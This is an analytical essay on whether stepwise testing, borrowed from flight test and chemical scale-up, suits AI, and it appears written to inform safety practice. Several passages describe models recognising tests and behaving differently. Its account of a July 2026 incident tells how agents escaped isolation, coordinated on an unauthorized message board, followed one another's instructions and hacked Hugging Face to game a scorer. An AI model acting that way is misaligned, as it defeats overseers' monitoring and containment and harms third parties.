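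A rule about large steps needs a way to measure them. Raw compute is an attractive measure because outsiders can estimate it by counting chips. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A regulator who monitored only compute could miss a large step that a company took by other means, such as better algorithms.

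Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a different measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and their loss is how badly they predict text they haven't seen. If a model gives the correct next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) probability *p*ᵢ at each of *n* places, then

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

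A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get feedback. *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed-Limit Idea* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. The scores come from an index that combines many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty.

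| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Boeing's E-6 team made a similar mistake when it increased airspeed in small steps but not the force of the rudder kick. A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

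### What AI developers took from other fields

Many of these practices resemble flight testing or chemical scale-up, but that doesn't show they were copied from either. Most of the documented borrowings are of other ideas. OpenAI says it draws on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles for layered defences, in which every layer has to fail before an accident can happen. This differs from increasing an aircraft's speed one test point at a time. Anthropic credits safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use, as an inspiration for its 2024 rules. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies follows the way bank supervisors work, according to Parekh.

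Chemical engineering isn't among the fields OpenAI names, and Anthropic's policy mentions chemistry only in connection with weapons. The 150 organizations that tried the Mythos preview did so through a programme that Anthropic presented as help for people defending computer systems, though it might remind an engineer of a pilot plant.

In 2023, Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force major and former flight test engineer, proposed applying envelope expansion directly to AI in *The Right Stuff for AI*. He suggests that developers begin testing in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design most, and use the results to set limits on where people may use the system and how it may behave. Software could enforce those limits or at least alert the operators when the system crossed one.

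O'Connor acknowledges several difficulties. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may keep changing if the system goes on learning. The same input can produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so bad behaviour can occur well inside the supposed limits. He doesn't know whether this is inherent to AI or whether the field merely lacks good instruments and decades of experience. Software companies have also tolerated more risk than test crews, because they can fix a program quickly and its failures had so far rarely killed anyone.

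Engineers can apply envelope expansion literally when an AI system flies a real aircraft. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that its computers can make it fly like other aircraft. From December 2022, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI pilots that had trained in simulation. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks. In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock battles against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. The safety pilots never had to take over during these fights.

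The team knew the F-16's limits well, so the main unknown was the AI pilot, which engineers kept changing. Over 21 flights, they altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. A good flight was therefore evidence about a version of the pilot that might differ slightly from the one used on the next flight.

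## Whether the conditions for stepwise testing hold for AI

AI developers have some advantages over flight crews and chemists. They can save copies of a model throughout its training, run the same test on each copy thousands of times, and go back to an earlier copy if a later one behaves badly. But unlike a wing or a chemical mixture, an AI model can sometimes recognize a test and act differently because of it. AI also meets some of the five conditions for stepwise testing much better than others.

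### Smooth trends and sudden jumps

The case for iterative deployment depends on what OpenAI calls a "continuous world", in which AI becomes steadily more useful without sudden jumps. OpenAI says that people who expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI) saw ChatGPT's release as harmful to safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Progress on some tasks has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison, so switching from one current model to another can double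 the score.

A jump like this can come from smooth underlying progress. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently, and the project fails if any step does.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 93% | 3% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Someone who measured single steps would see a modest, steady improvement and could forecast the rest of the table, but someone who counted only finished projects would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise. A cyberattack also takes many steps, so a model's ability to complete one could look negligible until shortly before the model could do it. Similarly, the damping of NASA's expendable test wing showed no trend until the wing had reached three quarters of its flutter speed. Developers can get earlier warning by scoring the parts of a dangerous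 task as well as the whole. However, real projects don't divide into 50 equal steps, and this effect may not explain why the index rose so fast.

Broad measures can also jump between releases. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. So although AI's average progress over a year is fairly described as gradual, that average is a poor guide to how much one new model will improve at a particular dangerous task.

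### What the tests measure

Developers look for two kinds of warning sign. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do things such as break into a computer. Alignment audits examine how it tends to behave, including whether it lies to users or works around restrictions.

AI capability scores don't yet warn of danger the way damping does in flight test. Flutter begins when damping falls to zero, and theory explains why. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems is more capable than one that solves 40%, but no theory gives the score at which serious harm becomes likely, so a developer can see the score rising without knowing how much safety margin is left.

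Some researchers are trying to build better instruments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on scales of overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). Graded scales are useful because minor overreach might become more common before anything serious happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) aims to measure how a model's behaviour shifts over time, which is close to plotting damping against airspeed.

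Behaviour alone would still be an incomplete warning sign, because the danger also depends on ability. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview safety report, Anthropic considered the model its best aligned so far by a significant margin. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times greater, even though a team that plotted only the rate of misbehaviour would see an improvement.

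### Models that recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

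For a test record and a real record picked at random, a model that guessed would give the test the higher score half the time. The weakest models did so about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Each company's newest tested model did best among that company's models, and the companies have since released stronger ones. Part of the result reflects writing style, because all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models to be real. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They also asked the models directly, so the results measure whether models can tell tests from real use, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

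This ability could make a warning sign move the wrong way. Take an imaginary model that behaves perfectly in any test it recognizes. If it misbehaves at rate *r* in real use and recognizes a fraction *a* of tests, then

misbehaviour seen in tests = *r*(1 − *a*)

| | Tests recognized | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Newer model | 90% | 2% | 0.2% |

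The newer model is twice as dangerous, but its test results are less than half as bad as the older model's. A developer who trusted this trend would take a larger step when a smaller one was needed.

Real models are less consistent than this. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing such remarks in models' written reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the effect on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction between models. A model might behave badly in a test because it has worked out that nothing there is real,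 in which case the test would overstate the danger.

Chemists can correct for the heat that a steel container absorbs because they know how much it absorbs, but nobody can yet make a similar correction for a model's awareness that it is being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it was in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

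A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of audit transcripts in which that activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without one, readers know that many audit results are skewed but not in which direction.

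### Small steps and the burden of proof

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. But he says in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that this may not be practical for OpenAI, because some new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

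The arithmetic supports Trager. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, one release a year means a ninefold step. Four equal steps would each be 1.7-fold, and twelve would each be 1.2-fold. But twelve releases a year would leave only a month to test each model, understand the results and strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic found even a three-month testing interval too short.

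Small steps between public releases also don't guarantee small steps inside the company, where staff may use or test a model that is never released. Developers can make the internal steps smaller by testing copies of a model saved during training. These steps can be much smaller than those in chemical scale-up because they need no new equipment, but a test that misses a danger in the final model will probably miss it in the earlier copies too.

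The size of a safe step also depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI attributes its slow release of GPT-2 in 2019 to the company's old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the release, disputes this. He says that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap, and that releasing the model in increments and sharing lessons at each one was already iterative deployment. The release schedule fits his description, but it doesn't establish what everyone at the company believed.

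Brundage's larger worry is that the new account makes past caution look foolish, so that anyone who wants to delay a release needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In a well-run flight test, the people who want to continue must show a reading with enough margin. If a company continues unless somebody proves danger, its evidence is mostly a count of releases that went well.

OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before a risk has fully developed, which is hard to reconcile with the attitude Brundage describes. Other critics doubt that the public should be part of the test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful abilities before the company has dealt with them.

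### An evaluation that did harm

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, when the US government restricted exports (Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*). But a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company therefore has to finish testing before it publishes the weights, just as an airliner's manufacturer has to finish testing before the plane carries passengers.

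Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, and in July 2026 the harm came before any release. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, running them in isolated virtual computers. To measure their full ability, it used weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking.

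| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team began a clean-up, which also erased the message board |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
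| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently and found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers. OpenAI says its scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

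Bosch's team at BASF put its experimental converters in concrete chambers, which held when the steel burst. OpenAI's isolated computers had the same purpose, and the company had tested them. But unlike a bursting converter, the agents searched their container for weaknesses and shared what they found. A container for a capable agent therefore has to withstand the abilities the test is meant to reveal, and the developer may not know in advance how great those are.

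OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, so it had a means of recovery. It didn't stop them because the people responding in July didn't understand what the team in May had seen. Monitors that read agents' written reasoning were running on much of OpenAI's other work but not on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

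The incident also produced the closest thing so far to a damping curve for AI. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, the agents had probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and communicated without permission more and more often. Both rates were measurable while little harm had been done, and both rose as the danger grew. But OpenAI found the trend only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. The trend comes from one run, and nobody knows what rate should have made the company stop.

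Some experts think talk of rogue agents is misleading. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated. On this view, a familiar fault did more damage because the models had become more capable. That makes the warning signs easier to choose, since developers already know to look for cheating, but the containment failure is just as serious.

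OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated the research model's weights and paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its August Risk Report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. One of the outside investigators warns in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last major warning before something worse.

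METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes after such incidents, as accident boards do in aviation and the chemical industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would need, including complete records, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour.

### From safe tests to autonomous use

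Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks gradual progress does not address the hardest problem. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he considers a future AI that can found and run an innovative company by itself for years. Nobody could specify exactly what this AI should do and in what conditions, as engineers can for a sensor, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

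Developers can safely test an AI only where it can't do much harm. Later, millions of copies might work together at great speed, invent technologies and be able to take power permanently. However small the steps in ability, at some point people would have to move from the safe setting to the dangerous one, and the AI would have to behave well the first time.

Byrnes compares this to a fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, wouldn't help, because each success would show only that the threshold was above the size tested.

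The analogy is convincing if physicists only learn from the small bombs whether the air caught fire. They could learn more if they measured how much energy the reacting air produced and lost, and had a theory of how both would change with size. Chemists compare a reaction's heat with its cooling in the same way. Byrnes wouldn't object, since he thinks that crossing the gap takes deep understanding, checked against many measurements. Some of his former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked even though they couldn't test it there first. But he argues that AI has no comparable theory, so developers don't know which measurements from a safe test would carry over.

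Readers of his essay suggested several ways around the problem. One proposed making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. He distinguished reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones, and pointed out that nobody has built a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

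Another reader suggested using the law as a specification, since it prohibits certain actions without prescribing how to run a company. Byrnes had already considered this idea in the essay, where he argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in the letter of the law, and that nobody knows how to make one reliably follow the spirit.

A more promising reply is that developers will have many AIs and can use some to check others, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Such redundancy works only if the parts tend to fail separately. The July incident gives this reply some support, because a few agents refused to take part and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But hundreds joined in, and OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused over doubts about running unauthorized code, then went ahead when another posted a message telling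 it to.

One commenter proposed a switch that cuts the power to a data centre and isn't connected to any network. Engineers understand switches far better than AI, so they could make this one very reliable. But somebody still has to know when to use it, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were involved in the break-in.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the future that Byrnes's argument assumes. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They agree that tests miss problems. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Microsoft's early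 Bing chatbot behaved very strangely in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite such failures as one reason cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving beyond the last. Developers moved testing from the track to the open road in small steps.

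This is a good answer where regulators or customers can insist on it, as they do with medical devices. Byrnes expects enormous profits to push companies towards full autonomy, and nobody can test that forecast yet. The essay also places AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development, and the July incident counts against that claim. No hospital or business had adopted the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so slow adoption gave no protection.

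### Several safeguards at once

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* accepts much of Byrnes's diagnosis. It predicts that the first AGI systems will arrive before anyone understands alignment as well as engineers understand aircraft, and that developers will therefore have to rely on trial and error. It proposes building about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, such as examining a model's internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring real use. If one finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again.

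The plan depends heavily on the word "independent". If each of *k* safeguards misses a dangerous model with probability *m*, and some shared weakness defeats all of them with probability *c*, then

chance that all of them miss it = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ

Six independent safeguards that each miss 30% of dangerous models would together miss about 0.07%. A 5% chance of a shared weakness raises that to about 5%, and adding more safeguards barely lowers it. Test awareness could be such a weakness, because a model that recognizes artificial situations might behave well in several kinds of test. Monitoring real use and examining internal activity may be less vulnerable to it.

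Anthropic acknowledges that developers who repeatedly change a model until it passes may be selecting for models that evade the tests. Even without that effect, how much a pass shows depends on how often training produces a well-aligned model. Suppose the tests pass every well-aligned model and 1% of misaligned ones. If 20% of training attempts produce a well-aligned model, about 4% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only 1% of attempts do, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. Developers can't easily find out how often training succeeds, because they would need to know which models were really aligned.

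According to the essay, the limit is between a handful of rounds, for a developer with two or three safeguards and bad luck, and perhaps thousands, for one with a full set of excellent safeguards. The essay also predicts that the approach will start failing once models reason much better than people, because they might find ways past the safeguards that no human tester had thought of. Anthropic hopes that earlier models will be doing much of the safety research by then.

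### Is there a calorimetry for AI?

Calorimetry works because a gram of mixture has the same chemistry as a full tank, the steel cell can contain the reaction, and the heat released per kilogram also applies at the larger scale. AI researchers have tests that meet some of these conditions.

In one approach, researchers give a model a known fault and check whether their instruments can detect it. Such a model is called a model organism. Hua and colleagues trained one to write a harmless kind of note in its computer code during tests but not in real use. By adjusting its internal activity, they could make it behave in a test as it did with real users. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes later work on cases where the same kind of model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

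Anthropic wants to go further and have one team build a misaligned model designed to get past all the safeguards. If the model succeeds, the safeguards need work, but its failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways. These experiments calibrate the tests for misalignment, much as engineers check a thermometer in boiling water. They don't measure how the company's next model will behave, since a fault that researchers introduce deliberately may look different from one that arises by itself.

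Running the real model with its safeguards reduced is closer to calorimetry, because the sample is the same as the product. OpenAI was running such a test in July when its containment failed. A single agent is like the mixture in a flask, but this test had 1,200 agents pooling their discoveries, which is more like a full tank. Chemists can calculate how cooling per litre falls as a vessel gets bigger, but no one has a formula for how the danger grows with the number of agents. A safe run with ten agents would therefore be little evidence that a run with a thousand is safe.

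After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of hacking test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly tested T2's recipe after the explosion. OpenAI can now repeat its measurement on every new model before giving it more freedom. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. But whether that reduction leaves enough of a safety margin depends on how much the model is used. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a company with a million such runs a day would still have about 100 attempts a day.
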